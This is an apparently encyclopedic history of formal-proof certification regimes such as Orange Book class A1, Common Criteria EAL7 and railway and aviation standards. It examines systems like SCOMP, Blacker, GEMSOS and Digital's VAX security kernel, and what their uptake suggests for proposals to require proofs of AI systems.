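# The Track Record of Certification Regimes for Formally Verified Systems

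## What formal high-assurance certification asks for

Software certification is a judgement, by a public authority or a body acting for it, that a system is fit for use where a failure could kill people or expose secrets. In most fields that judgement rests on documents, reviews and tests. Since the 1980s a few certification regimes have also asked developers for mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, or given them credit for supplying it. The US Department of Defense started this in 1983 with its criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book. The idea carried over in the 1990s to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. Standards for flight software and railway signalling also allow for proof, on different terms. People are again asking how well all this worked, because some people now want to require similar proofs for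 AI systems.

These regimes grade assurance, meaning the grounds for believing that a system does what its specification says, rather than the system's features. The Common Criteria use seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which record how thoroughly evaluators examined the product. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) warns against reading the level as a measure of security. A highly rated product that lacks the right features can protect its owner less well than a lower-rated product that has them.

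### Testing and proof

Even a small function can have too many possible inputs to test them all. One example takes two whole numbers, lo and hi, with lo no greater than hi, and returns a number halfway between them. If both lie between 0 and 2³¹ − 1 (2,147,483,647), the largest value that fits in a signed 32-bit integer, there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 73 years to try them all, so a tester has to pick a sample, and will probably pick small numbers and a few round ones.

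The obvious code for the midpoint is (lo + hi) / 2. It passes every test in which both numbers are below a billion. But if lo is 1.5 billion and hi is 2 billion, the sum is 3.5 billion, which does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. On most machines the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the function returns about −397 million.

Anyone who tries to prove the function correct runs into this at once. The specification might be that for all lo and hi with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1, the result m satisfies lo ≤ m ≤ hi, and no intermediate value leaves the 32-bit range. The prover must then show that lo + hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1. This does not follow from the assumptions, so the proof sticks at exactly the operation that contains the fault. Rewrite the code as lo + (hi − lo) / 2 and the proof goes through:

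- Call the difference d = hi − lo. Since 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, d lies between 0 and hi, so it fits in 32 bits.
- Half of d, rounded down, lies between 0 and d.
- Adding that half to lo gives a number between lo and lo + d, and lo + d is hi.

That is the whole argument, and it covers all 2.3 × 10¹⁸ cases.

RATP, which runs the Paris Metro, saw the same difference on a larger scale at the end of the 1980s with SACEM, its first software-based train control system. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that on-site trials revealed unsafe behaviour after validation had finished. Software experts then attempted a proof by hand, which let the project fix safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. The account is specific but not neutral, since Bonvoisin works for RATP, which has promoted formal proof ever since.

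CENELEC, the European body that writes the railway software standard, is much more skeptical. *Railway Applications* (2023) states in its introduction that nobody knows how to prove a reasonably complex safety program free of faults, especially faults of specification and design. The two positions are compatible because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and it can succeed even when the specification is wrong. The specification of the midpoint function above, for example, is too weak because a function that always returned lo would satisfy it.

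### Design proof and code proof

Regimes differ in which part of the work they require developers to prove. In security, developers start from a security model, a mathematical statement of the policy the system must enforce. The classic one is the Bell–LaPadula model of the 1970s, written for computers that hold classified files. A program may read a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification, and may write to a file only if its clearance is no higher than the file's classification, so it cannot copy secrets into a less classified file. Developers prove by induction that the policy always holds. They show that the system starts in a secure state and that every permitted operation takes a secure state to another secure state, so no sequence of operations can end in an insecure one.

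A formal specification is more detailed than the policy. It describes the system's required behaviour in mathematical language, so that people can prove theorems about it, and typically gives the effect of each operation that a user or program can call. A design proof shows that the specification satisfies the policy, and a code proof shows that the program implements the specification.

Proving a design is very different from proving the code, as the midpoint function shows. A designer who specifies the midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2, over the ordinary whole numbers of mathematics, can prove that the result always lies between lo and hi. That proof is sound, but it doesn't cover the code, where numbers have 32 bits and lo + hi can overflow. Class A1, the highest class in the Orange Book, required a design proof and let developers argue informally that the code matched the specification. The Orange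 Book left proof of the source code to a future class, because most of the improvements it envisioned beyond A1 were out of reach of the technology of the time. Describing a system as "formally verified" is therefore incomplete without stating what was verified against what.

Even a code proof leaves much to trust. Most such proofs concern source code, which a compiler then translates into machine instructions, and compilers have bugs. The hardware may not behave as its manual describes. The environment may also break an assumption. The midpoint proof, for example, does not apply if another part of the program calls the function with lo greater than hi. A train controller's environment includes the data describing a particular line. Bonvoisin reports that RATP checks that data with a separate tool because a proof about the general software does not cover it. The proof tools also need scrutiny,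 as the US government acknowledged in the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems*, addressed to vendors who built tools for Orange Book developers. Finally, no theorem can show whether the specification captures what people wanted from the system.

### Who takes part, and what a certificate covers

In *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) compared the Common Criteria with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. They drew on the standards' documents, earlier papers and interviews with 18 practitioners, and found much the same roles in both. The developer produces the evidence, an evaluator checks it, and an authority oversees the evaluators.

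Under the Common Criteria, the developer writes a security target, a document that describes the product and lists the security requirements the developer claims it meets. The developer submits this document and supporting evidence to a private testing laboratory, which checks the evidence against the claims, runs its own tests and searches for vulnerabilities. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and publishes the result. Members of an international arrangement, of which there were 31 in 2021, recognize each other's certificates within limits. In aviation, manufacturers and their suppliers produce the evidence, and evaluators accredited by the aviation authority review it at four stages of development. In rail, an independent assessor checks the evidence.

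The buyer is the fourth party, and sometimes the most important. Groups of users often write the protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall or an operating system, and a large buyer can insist on a particular level. But under the Common Criteria, the developer chooses and pays the laboratory. Ferreira and colleagues report a persistent complaint that developers can shop for an evaluation that is cheap, quick or lenient. A machine-checkable proof should leave less room for leniency, though a person still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one.

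A certificate applies only to the target of evaluation, an exact product version with an exact boundary. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) allows that target to be a whole product or one component of it, but forbids presenting an evaluation of the component as an evaluation of the whole. The accompanying guidance may permit only one configuration of a product that customers can set up in hundreds of ways. Everything outside the boundary counts as the operational environment, and evaluators do not check that it provides the security the product relies on, partly because checking every control could make evaluation unaffordable. Sun and colleagues give typical assumptions about the environment: the operators have had training, the room is physically secure, and the device will not be connected to an insecure network. If a customer connects it to one anyway, the certificate is still accurate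 but no longer applies to the way the device is being used.

A certificate also covers only a specific version of a product. In a July 2026 notice in the Cyber Centre's *Common Criteria* guidance, Canada's certification body told users of a certified Cisco router to update its software because of a critical vulnerability. It added that the repaired version has no Common Criteria certificate, as it had in a May notice about a Citrix product. Nothing suggests that either product came with a formal proof, but an EAL7 certificate is tied to a version in the same way, so customers can face the same choice between the evaluated version and the repaired one. The Cyber Centre also tells buyers that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

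### Required, recommended and optional proof

| Regime | Top level | Sector | Authority | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book (1983) | Class A1 | Computers holding classified US government data | National Computer Security Center | Required |
| Common Criteria | EAL7, with EAL6 just below | Security products, from chips to network devices | National certification bodies | Required at EAL6 and EAL7 |
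| DO-178C (2011) | Level A | Software in aircraft | Aviation authorities | Optional, as an alternative means of meeting objectives |
| EN 50128 (2001, since replaced) | SIL4 | Railway control and protection | Independent assessors, within national rail approval | Highly recommended at SIL3 and SIL4 |

The last column needs careful reading because a product needs proof only to earn the label, and the label is usually voluntary. Class A1 requires proof, and EAL6 and EAL7 require it to differing extents. A company that finds EAL7 too demanding can sell its product with a lower level, or with none, unless a buyer objects.

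In aviation and rail, the severity of a possible failure fixes the level, but the supplier can choose the kind of evidence. Aviation software whose failure could be catastrophic, for example, has to meet Level A, and DO-178C accepts formal methods as one way of doing so. The railway standard EN 50128 has long ranked formal methods as highly recommended at its top two levels. According to *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021), this helped make rail a traditional area for experimenting with formal tools. But as Bonvoisin points out, the standard did not forbid a process based entirely on tests.

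"Highly recommended" has a precise meaning here. CENELEC replaced EN 50128 with a new standard, EN 50716, in 2023, and national bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicted with it. Under the rules that CENELEC sets out there, a developer who skips a highly recommended technique must record the reasons for using an alternative. The assessor must accept certain approved combinations of techniques, provided the developer has applied them correctly, and may accept others. One approved combination for software architecture at SIL4 consists of defensive programming, error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology, and one further technique from a list of five. Modelling is on that list, and a developer may pick something else. Performance testing, on the other hand, is mandatory at SIL3 and SIL4. (The scale also has a grade of "not recommended",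 which artificial intelligence and machine learning receive at every level from SIL1 to SIL4.)

A buyer can partly turn a recommendation into a requirement. RATP wanted its suppliers to use the B method, in which developers refine a formal specification into code and prove each step. According to Bonvoisin, European procurement rules prevented RATP from requiring B, so its tenders asked for B or another method that the bidder could show had equivalent proving capacity. Some suppliers responded with semi-formal methods, which use mathematical models but include no proof.

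What a regime's history shows depends on what the regime requires. If a label requires proof but developers can choose whether to seek it, a short list of certified products shows that few developers thought the label worth the trouble, but not what happened to the products that went without it. Other regimes require systems to reach a certain level but leave proof optional. Their lists of certified systems are long, and many of those systems reached their level by testing and review, so their safety record reflects the whole standard. Crediting proof with any of that record requires looking at the particular projects that used proof and, ideally, at comparable ones that did not.

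### How to judge a regime

Four measures make the cases comparable: uptake, cost and delay, behaviour in service, and survival.

Uptake is the number of products that reached the top level. Low uptake may mean that proof was too hard, or just that few buyers wanted it. Few products were expected to reach the top levels anyway. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) describes EAL7 as practical, for now, only for products whose security functions are narrow enough for extensive formal analysis.

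Cost and delay cover the money, staff time and months that proof and evaluation add before a product can ship. Good figures are scarce, and some of the most striking are forecasts. The European project 4SECURail projected that the benefits of formal methods in railway signalling would be 5.05 times their cost, a figure that *Software is infrastructure* (2025) repeats. An account of what a finished project spent would be more useful.

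Behaviour in service means what went wrong after certification, and where. A fault in the proved part of a system would be strong evidence against proof, while a fault in something the proof assumed, or outside the certificate's boundary, is evidence against where people drew that boundary. A clean record is also hard to interpret. Ferreira and colleagues quote a critic who calls faith in DO-178C and similar standards "superstition, not science or engineering". Years of safe flying do not refute that critic, because aircraft also have backup systems, trained crews and extensive testing.

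An assurance level survives if the authority keeps it and buyers go on using it, but one can happen without the other. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (April 2026), the current international text of the assurance levels, still contains EAL6 and EAL7. Yet Ferreira and colleagues describe how, by 2019, the United States accepted evaluations only against approved protection profiles, which gave the developer no choice of level.

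## Orange Book class A1 and the systems that achieved it

Class A1 grew out of the US military's need to keep secrets on computers shared by people with different security clearances. By 1970, for example, the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to handle its occasional classified missions on the same mainframes as its ordinary work, and to let people without clearances use those machines. Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that a Pentagon task force had just advised that no technology of the time could make this safe. Serious attempts to break into existing systems also seemed always to succeed, even after expensive patching, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

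### The reference monitor and the Bell–LaPadula rules

In 1972 an Air Force panel named after the consultant James Anderson proposed a different kind of design, using ideas from Roger Schell, the major who had commissioned the study. It centres on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor must also protect itself from tampering and be small enough to analyse and test completely. A security kernel implements the monitor as a small core that sits directly on the hardware, underneath the rest of the operating system. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in the operating system cannot break the security policy. Its small size also made proof look practical. One early demonstration kernel had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

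The kernel enforces the two Bell–LaPadula rules, "no read up" and "no write down". Suppose a planner with a Secret clearance and a clerk with no clearance share the airlift computer. The planner keeps a Secret file of flight times, and the clerk keeps an unclassified file of cargo weights. "No read up" prevents the clerk from opening the flight times, and "no write down" prevents the planner from writing to the cargo file while reading the flight times.

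The second rule is needed because the Air Force trusts the planner with secrets but has no reason to trust every program the planner runs. The clerk could write a Trojan horse, a useful sorting program with a hidden extra function, and offer it to the planner. Once the planner runs it, the program has the planner's clearance and can read the flight times. Without the second rule, it could then copy them into the cargo file for the clerk to collect. Under the rule, the kernel blocks that write whatever the program is for, so nobody has to inspect the program.

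Real systems need exceptions to the second rule. A program that manages printing routinely breaks it, because the program has to read Secret files and also send unclassified files to an unclassified printer. Designers exempted such programs, called trusted subjects, and then had to show that each one never mixed information from different levels. The developer has to get both the kernel and the trusted subjects right. Together they form the trusted computing base, which can be much larger than the kernel.

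### Covert channels

The two rules govern files, but programs that share a machine can signal to each other in other ways. Most systems refuse to let one program change a file while another is reading it. The planner's Trojan horse may read the clerk's cargo file but not write to it, so it can open the file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The clerk's program tries to write to the file at agreed times and notes whether the system refuses. At a hundred attempts a second, a page of 3,000 characters would leak in about four minutes.

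This is a covert storage channel, because the file lock stores each bit. In a covert timing channel, the Trojan horse varies how long the other program has to wait, for example by keeping the processor busy until a chosen moment. Programs can use almost anything they share as a covert channel, including the amount of free disk space. Developers in the 1970s found that they could not close every channel without badly slowing the machine for legitimate users, so they settled for making the channels slow. A proof that a kernel enforces the Bell–LaPadula rules does not rule out any of these leaks, so covert channels needed a separate analysis.

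### What A1 required

Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, describes an A1 product as essentially a B3 product (the class below) with a formally verified design. Schaefer helped write the Orange Book as chief scientist of the centre that ran the evaluations, later called the National Computer Security Center, within the National Security Agency (NSA). B3 products already needed a formal model of the security policy. To move up to A1, a developer mainly had to:

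- write a formal top-level specification of the trusted computing base's interface;
- prove, with a tool that the center had endorsed, that the specification satisfied the model;
- show by less formal means that the code matched the specification;
- search the specification for covert channels using formal methods.

The proof goes through the specification one operation at a time. For example, the specification might let a program open a file for reading only if the program's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification, and every file the program already has open for writing is classified at least as high as the new one. If the system obeyed both Bell–LaPadula rules before the file was opened, it is still secure afterwards. Opening the file adds only a read permission, and the first condition ensures that this permission obeys "no read up", while the second ensures that it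 obeys "no write down". With hundreds of conditions and many kinds of object, such arguments become long enough to need a machine.

A design proof can also succeed for a system that nobody would call secure. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which responds to any request by reducing every user and file to the lowest classification. After that, no access counts as reading up or writing down, and McLean argued that the central theorem of the Bell-LaPadula model still held. MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether this refutes the model. At the least, System Z illustrates a specification problem that a design proof against the same model would not expose.

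A1 also covered how developers built and delivered the software. They had to generate each new version from source code, using a strictly controlled compiler. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell trace this rule to their 1974 study of Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security in mind. In that study, they pointed out that a doctored compiler could insert a hidden entry point into the operating system, and could reinsert its malicious code whenever someone recompiled the compiler.

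### Why the Orange Book stopped at design proof

Early plans for the criteria went beyond A1. A 1979 proposal by Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a research organisation working for the Air Force, included a level for proof of the source code, and the first public draft of the Orange Book in 1982 had a class A2, "Verified Implementation", above A1. The drafters dropped A2 before the official version came out in August 1983. According to Schaefer, they saw no sense in keeping a class that was by definition beyond the state of the art and would have to be redefined if code proof ever became practical.

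The Encrypted Packet Interface provides the best evidence of how far off code-level proof of a kernel was. It was a program of just over 4,000 lines and one of the few early verification projects that anyone finished. Highly trained specialists had verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one specialist would need roughly 7 to 20 years to prove a kernel of 10,000 lines. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that fewer than 200 people could do this kind of work. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already tried to prove a kernel down to its lowest-level code, and stopped after 35 to 40 percent.

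A defence agency could have paid for 20 years of specialist labour on one important kernel, but each change to the code may require new proof. This is part of why experts disagreed about whether code proof was the right goal. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, argued in 1985 that nobody should trust a program with a verified design until someone had shown that the running program implemented that design. They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification, and called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof".

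Peter Neumann of SRI thought proving a system's design was a sensible use of limited effort. He said that by the time anyone had proved a system from top to bottom, the vendor would be several versions ahead. Code proofs were also irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design.

Experience at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, supported Boyer and Moore's warning about separate teams. In its early projects, the coding got ahead of the formal specification. Programmers departed from the design, nobody updated the documents, and the specification ended up describing code that already existed. A proof about such a specification could still expose a bad design, as Neumann wanted, but too late to guide the programmers.

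### SCOMP, Blacker and GEMSOS

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was the first system to reach A1. It began as a communications front end for a planned high-security version of Multics and survived when the Air Force ended that project in 1976. MacKenzie and Pottinger date its rating to 1985, although Lipner's yearly totals fit 1984 better.

SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and the trusted software outside it had about 10,000 lines of C, so the system was far larger than the early demonstration kernel. According to people who knew the project, the proof tools were slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely. In many places people had to fill the gaps with tedious analysis by hand. The design proof behind the first A1 rating therefore depended partly on manual work that the tools were supposed to replace. Honeywell corrected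 technical problems found during evaluation, but Schaefer recalls that arguments over vaguely worded requirements also wasted a great deal of time. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even.

Blacker, from the System Development Corporation, was a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, a military computer network. Work started in 1984, and Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of detailed evaluation. This time the company tried to keep the proof consistent with the code. It taught the programmers the formal notation, trained the proof team in the programming tools, and made that team responsible for quality control of the design documents and later the code. The team found many problems early by reading the documents and code. On average it wrote and proved each specification about three times before reaching a workable level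 of detail.

Blacker's design proof covered access control but not cryptography, although the system needed both for its purpose of protecting communications. The developers considered one formal policy for both but decided that this was beyond the state of the art. They had no earlier examples of a formal specification for the cryptographic part to follow.

GEMSOS, the third system, is a general-purpose security kernel that Schell developed in the mid-1980s, after leaving government. According to the *GemSeal Guard* brochure, for a later product based on the kernel, the NSA evaluated GEMSOS at A1 as part of a larger product, the Gemini Trusted Network Processor. Schaefer calls it an "A1 M-component", a label from the rules for evaluating parts of a network, in which M stands for mandatory access control. The rating therefore applied to a component that enforced the Bell–LaPadula kind of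 policy, which a customer would combine with other components for tasks such as identifying users. The brochure also says that the NSA used GEMSOS in Blacker to manage and distribute cryptographic keys, so two of the very few A1 systems shared a kernel.

### Counting the A1 evaluations

Lipner compiled a table of Orange Book evaluations from the NSA's historical list of evaluated products. It counts 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including four at A1. Lipner also describes what the center had completed by 1990, which makes it possible to divide the totals into two periods:

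| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B1 and below | 17 | 44 | 61 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

The table counts evaluations rather than products, so a product can appear more than once if several versions were evaluated, and it does not name the products. SCOMP, Blacker and the Gemini processor would account for three of the four A1 entries if the table included Blacker, which was a government programme rather than an ordinary commercial product. The fourth is probably a Boeing server for secure local area networks, which often appears in lists of A1 systems, although neither Lipner nor MacKenzie and Pottinger mention it. It is easy to confuse with another secure network product, which had reached only B2 by 1990 and was probably the subject of the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report, Verdix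 Corporation, Secure Local Area Network* (1990).

Twelve of the fifteen evaluations at B2 or above date from after 1990, but Lipner finds no new projects aimed at these classes in that period. Some of the evaluations were of later versions of SCOMP, and two were of a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers. Several of the others were probably projects from the 1980s whose evaluations had finally finished.

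### Why so few buyers wanted A1

The center had expected vendors to start at C2, a class for ordinary commercial systems, and move up as the market grew. Earlier estimates gave some reason for optimism. The Anderson panel had estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the NSA had guessed that a properly designed monitor, the core of an operating system, would cost perhaps 10 percent more than a minimal one.

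When Honeywell considered moving SCOMP to better hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5 percent more of the market than a B3 rating. The company stopped its formal work and aimed for B3. This was one firm's internal estimate, but it is unusually informative. A B3 product faced many of the same obstacles, including lengthy evaluation and export controls, so the comparison comes close to isolating demand for the design proof and the other A1 extras, suggesting that there was very little.

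Part of the trouble was that government agencies did not buy what they had asked for. One developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements that agencies then waived or weakened. Schaefer remembers a procurement officer who refused to let the Air Force specify a B2 system, reasoning that the requirement would be anticompetitive because Multics was the only one available. He also remembers customers who demanded A1 for closed installations where B1 would have been enough, and at least one who asked for A2, a class that did not exist.

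Evaluation was free, but it could last for years, and the hardware was often out of date by the end, which made the products less attractive. Digital cancelled its VAX security kernel, built for A1, in 1990, citing an insufficient market. Evaluators made matters worse by treating each interpretation of the Orange Book as a precedent. Schaefer describes the resulting "criteria creep", in which every clarification seemed to add a requirement, while developers waited weeks, months or even years to learn whether a design was acceptable. Vendors complained that many evaluators were recent graduates who knew less than the engineers whose work they were judging.

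Export controls cut the market further. The State Department restricted sales of B3 and A1 operating systems, even to close NATO allies, partly because secure computers abroad would make American intelligence gathering harder. The controls also covered the endorsed proof tools. By 1992, the NSA's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* listed the tools developers could use for A1, but fewer people could obtain them. The tools also had to run on the center's Multics machine, while the rest of the industry was moving to individual workstations. Stephen Walker, who had led the Pentagon's computer security programme, complained that the conversion work this required used up developers' energy without advancing the technology.

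Civilian customers might have made up the difference, but they did not have the military's system of clearances. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them. Military users did not always like the controls either. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable. According to Schaefer, even the center's director and most of its office chiefs would not use the products on its list.

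The center eventually shifted its aim to class C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the campaign to enforce it had the slogan "C2 by '92". Class C2 requires passwords, audit records and controls that let users decide who can open their files. It does not require Bell–LaPadula rules or proof of any kind. The policy succeeded in making C2 evaluations common, partly because most vendors submitted their standard operating systems anyway.

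### Lipner's verdict and the replies

Lipner was involved from the start, serving on the Anderson panel, reviewing the Orange Book, and later cancelling the VAX kernel as a manager at Digital. The regime aimed to create a rich supply of high-assurance systems, and by that measure Lipner finds it hard to call it anything but a failure. It did better at persuading vendors to add basic security features, though they might have added those anyway. Lipner concludes that the regime did more harm than good, because government was too small a market to change how vendors built products, and because the criteria drew researchers into "blind alleys" such as formal models of mandatory security.

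Schaefer defends the criteria and blames the center's slow, overcautious evaluations for driving vendors away. Schaefer also admits drafting mistakes. The criteria gave no requirement more weight than another, so a system with an excellent kernel could fail on a minor point. KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM system that the 1982 draft had named as a candidate for A1, would have received a D, the lowest grade, because its kernel could not distinguish between individual users sharing a virtual machine. Better drafting might have produced a few more A1 systems, but it would not obviously have changed Honeywell's estimate, since the same evaluators handled B3.

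Schell defends A1 by arguing that only it dealt seriously with subversion, the kind of attack it was meant to stop. During their study of Multics, he and Karger planted a hidden entry point in the development system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon, and nobody found it until about a year after Karger and Schell had published a report containing a hint about it. This is a good argument for A1 as a whole, but a weaker one for its design proof, which covers the specification and could miss an entry point hidden in the code. The protection came largely from checking the code against the specification and controlling how developers compiled and delivered it.

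Aesec's *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) cites Schell's estimate that a high-assurance kernel takes 10 to 15 years and tens of millions of dollars to build and evaluate, but that developers can then reuse it to deliver a new secure system in a couple of years. Aesec, Schell's company, sells GEMSOS and so has an interest in this claim, but Blacker's use of the kernel shows that reuse was possible. The difficulty was finding enough customers to share the initial cost.

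Schell says that at least half a dozen operating systems with security kernels ran for years, some for decades, under threat from hostile states with no reported security patches. The lack of reported patches is only weak evidence that there was nothing to fix, because these systems had few users, many of them in organisations that do not publish their security problems.

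## Digital's VAX security kernel, built for A1 and cancelled in 1990

Digital Equipment Corporation was one of the world's largest computer makers in the 1980s. Its VAX machines ran VMS, Digital's own operating system, or ULTRIX, its version of Unix. From 1981 to 1990, Digital also developed a security kernel for these machines, aiming for an A1 rating. Its developers used the working kernel every day and outside users tested it, but Digital cancelled it before finishing the formal specification or selling a copy. Some later accounts, such as Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko's *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012), call it VAX/SVS.

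### Why Digital chose virtual machines

In mid-1979 Digital began planning to make the VAX more secure, starting with improvements to VMS that eventually became part of the standard product. The conventional way to get stronger security was to write a new security kernel and run an emulator on top of it, which would give existing VMS programs the services they expected. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) explains why Digital decided against this. The emulator would have cost about as much to develop as VMS had, and Digital would have had to update it whenever VMS changed. Customers who wanted Unix would have needed a second emulator. The team considered these costs too high for "the limited market" it expected for A1 systems.

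Digital instead built a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several, each able to run its own operating system. The monitor had to imitate only the VAX hardware, which was simpler than VMS and changed less often, so the team had a smaller and more stable interface to specify.

The planner and the clerk from the airlift example could share a VAX by working in separate virtual machines, the planner's labelled Secret and the clerk's unclassified, each with its own copy of VMS. The kernel controls access to whole virtual disks rather than individual files, so under the Bell–LaPadula rules the planner's machine may read the clerk's disk but not write to it. If the clerk exploits a bug in VMS and takes over the unclassified machine completely, the kernel still keeps that machine away from the Secret disk. According to Karger and colleagues, a compromised virtual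 machine could at worst affect others that shared disk volumes with it.

Users logged in to the kernel before they reached any virtual machine. Each user communicated with a small trusted program called a server, over a connection that ordinary programs could not intercept, and typed a command naming the virtual machine they wanted. The kernel then checked whether to let them connect to that machine. Servers ran only code from the trusted computing base, so nobody could insert a Trojan horse into this step.

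### Changing the VAX to run virtual machines

The VAX was badly suited to a virtual machine monitor. An operating system is written to have full control of the hardware, which a monitor cannot allow, so the monitor usually runs each operating system with reduced privileges. When the operating system issues an instruction that would reveal or change the processor's privileged state, the hardware traps, meaning it stops the instruction and transfers control to the monitor, which carries out a safe equivalent.

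Several sensitive VAX instructions did not trap. One of them reported the processor's status, including its privilege level, so an operating system in a virtual machine could have read a lower privilege level than it expected and behaved wrongly. Digital fixed this by changing the processor's microcode, the low-level program that carries out its instructions. The company added a bit to mark when the processor was running a virtual machine, and made the sensitive instructions check that bit.

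The VAX also had four levels of privilege, called user, supervisor, executive and kernel. VMS used all four, but the security kernel had to run at the most privileged level, which left three for the virtual machines. The team therefore ran each virtual machine's executive and kernel levels at the real executive level. This meant that code at a virtual machine's executive level could interfere with its kernel. VMS lost some protection against its own bugs but was no less secure, because it already let executive-level programs move up to kernel level at any time. ULTRIX was unaffected because it did not use the executive level.

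Digital also compromised on input and output. VAX programs controlled disks and printers by reading and writing special memory locations, and simulating every such access in the kernel would have been slow. Instead, the operating system in each virtual machine put all the details of a request in memory and then executed a single instruction that trapped to the kernel. VMS and ULTRIX needed new device drivers for this, though customers' applications could run unmodified. The drivers took a few engineer-years to write, about as much work as supporting a new VAX model.

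### A large kernel and an unfinished specification

The team built the kernel in strict layers. Code in one layer could rely on the layers below it but not on those above, so a reviewer could check the lowest layer first and then treat it as settled while checking the next. The team also left out features that virtual machine monitors often had. For example, it designed the hardware changes so that the monitor could run inside one of its own virtual machines, which would have helped with debugging. It never wrote the software for this because the extra code would have complicated the trusted computing base.

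Even so, the kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, and proving its design was a large job. The formal top-level specification would have exceeded 12,000 lines, longer than SCOMP's entire kernel, and a reviewer would have had to understand it to know what the proof established.

Digital never completed that specification. In 1990 the team was still writing it in Ina Jo, a specification language from the System Development Corporation, and proving theorems about the parts it had written. One participant later said that the formal work and the system development never achieved "ideal coupling", a milder version of the problem Boyer and Moore had warned about. The developers were confident that the kernel would earn its A1 rating, but this remains uncertain because it had only reached the National Computer Security Center's Design Analysis Phase, in which evaluators studied a design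 before the formal evaluation began.

### Timing channels and speed

Virtual machines share a processor, memory and disks, which makes covert timing channels possible. For example, a Trojan horse in the planner's machine can send a 1 by keeping the connection to memory busy, and a program in the clerk's machine can detect the delay by timing its own memory accesses. The kernel could not stop the machines from sharing memory without slowing everyone down, so the team tried to deny them the accurate clock that the channel also needed. It developed techniques called fuzzy time, which added random errors to every clock a virtual machine could see, including indirect ones such as the moment when a disk finished a task.

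In an invented example, a receiving program with an accurate clock can detect a delay of a tenth of a millisecond, so the sender can transmit several thousand bits a second. If every clock may be wrong by up to 10 milliseconds, the receiver can't reliably distinguish so short a delay from clock error. The sender has to use delays of tens of milliseconds or repeat each bit many times, and the rate falls below a hundred bits a second. The channel still exists, but copying a large file through it takes far longer. The inaccurate clocks also affect legitimate programs.

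Early security kernels had a reputation for being slow, and the team worked hard on performance. The best evidence of success is that the developers moved their own work onto the kernel. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers shared one VAX 8800, a large model, to edit text, compile programs and build new versions of the system. Karger and colleagues call the response time adequate and believe this was the first security kernel to support its own developers. Their account is good evidence of reliability, because a group with deadlines would not have tolerated frequent crashes. It is weaker evidence of speed, because the same machine might have served many more people without the kernel.

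### Nine years from conception to cancellation

| Year | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Digital conceives the project |
| 1982 | A feasibility study reaches a favourable conclusion |
| 1984 | A research prototype is running |
| Late 1989 | Full field testing begins outside the company |
| 1990 | Digital cancels the kernel |

The prototype took three years, and getting from there to a full field test took about five more. Karger and colleagues say the project was meant to find out what separates a research kernel from one of production quality, and what the difference costs. Besides meeting the A1 requirements, the kernel had to support two operating systems, run on standard hardware apart from the microcode, perform acceptably, and meet commercial product standards. A B1 or unrated product would also have needed much of this work, so it is unclear from the timetable how many of the five years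 went on assurance.

Participants called the field test "highly successful". But by then the VAX models the kernel ran on were near the end of their commercial life, and were slow and expensive next to Digital's newest machines. The kernel depended on details of each model, so it did not automatically work on others. For example, it did not run on the VAX 8820, 8830 or 8840, because their microcode and consoles were different. To shorten development, Digital had also left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential users complained.

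### Why Digital cancelled the kernel

Steven Lipner, the responsible manager, cancelled the kernel. He said there were not enough buyers, and he judged that cancelling it was better business than shipping it and "living with an unprofitable offering". Some of the people who worked on it thought there were enough potential users.

Lipner could be expected to defend his own decision, but *Oral history interview with Steven B. Lipner* (2012) describes him as a leader of Digital's effort to build an A1 system. The team had also already cited the weak market as a reason for choosing virtual machines, so he did not invent it afterwards. The two sides may also have been talking about different things, since a few dozen military and intelligence sites could have needed the kernel without covering its costs.

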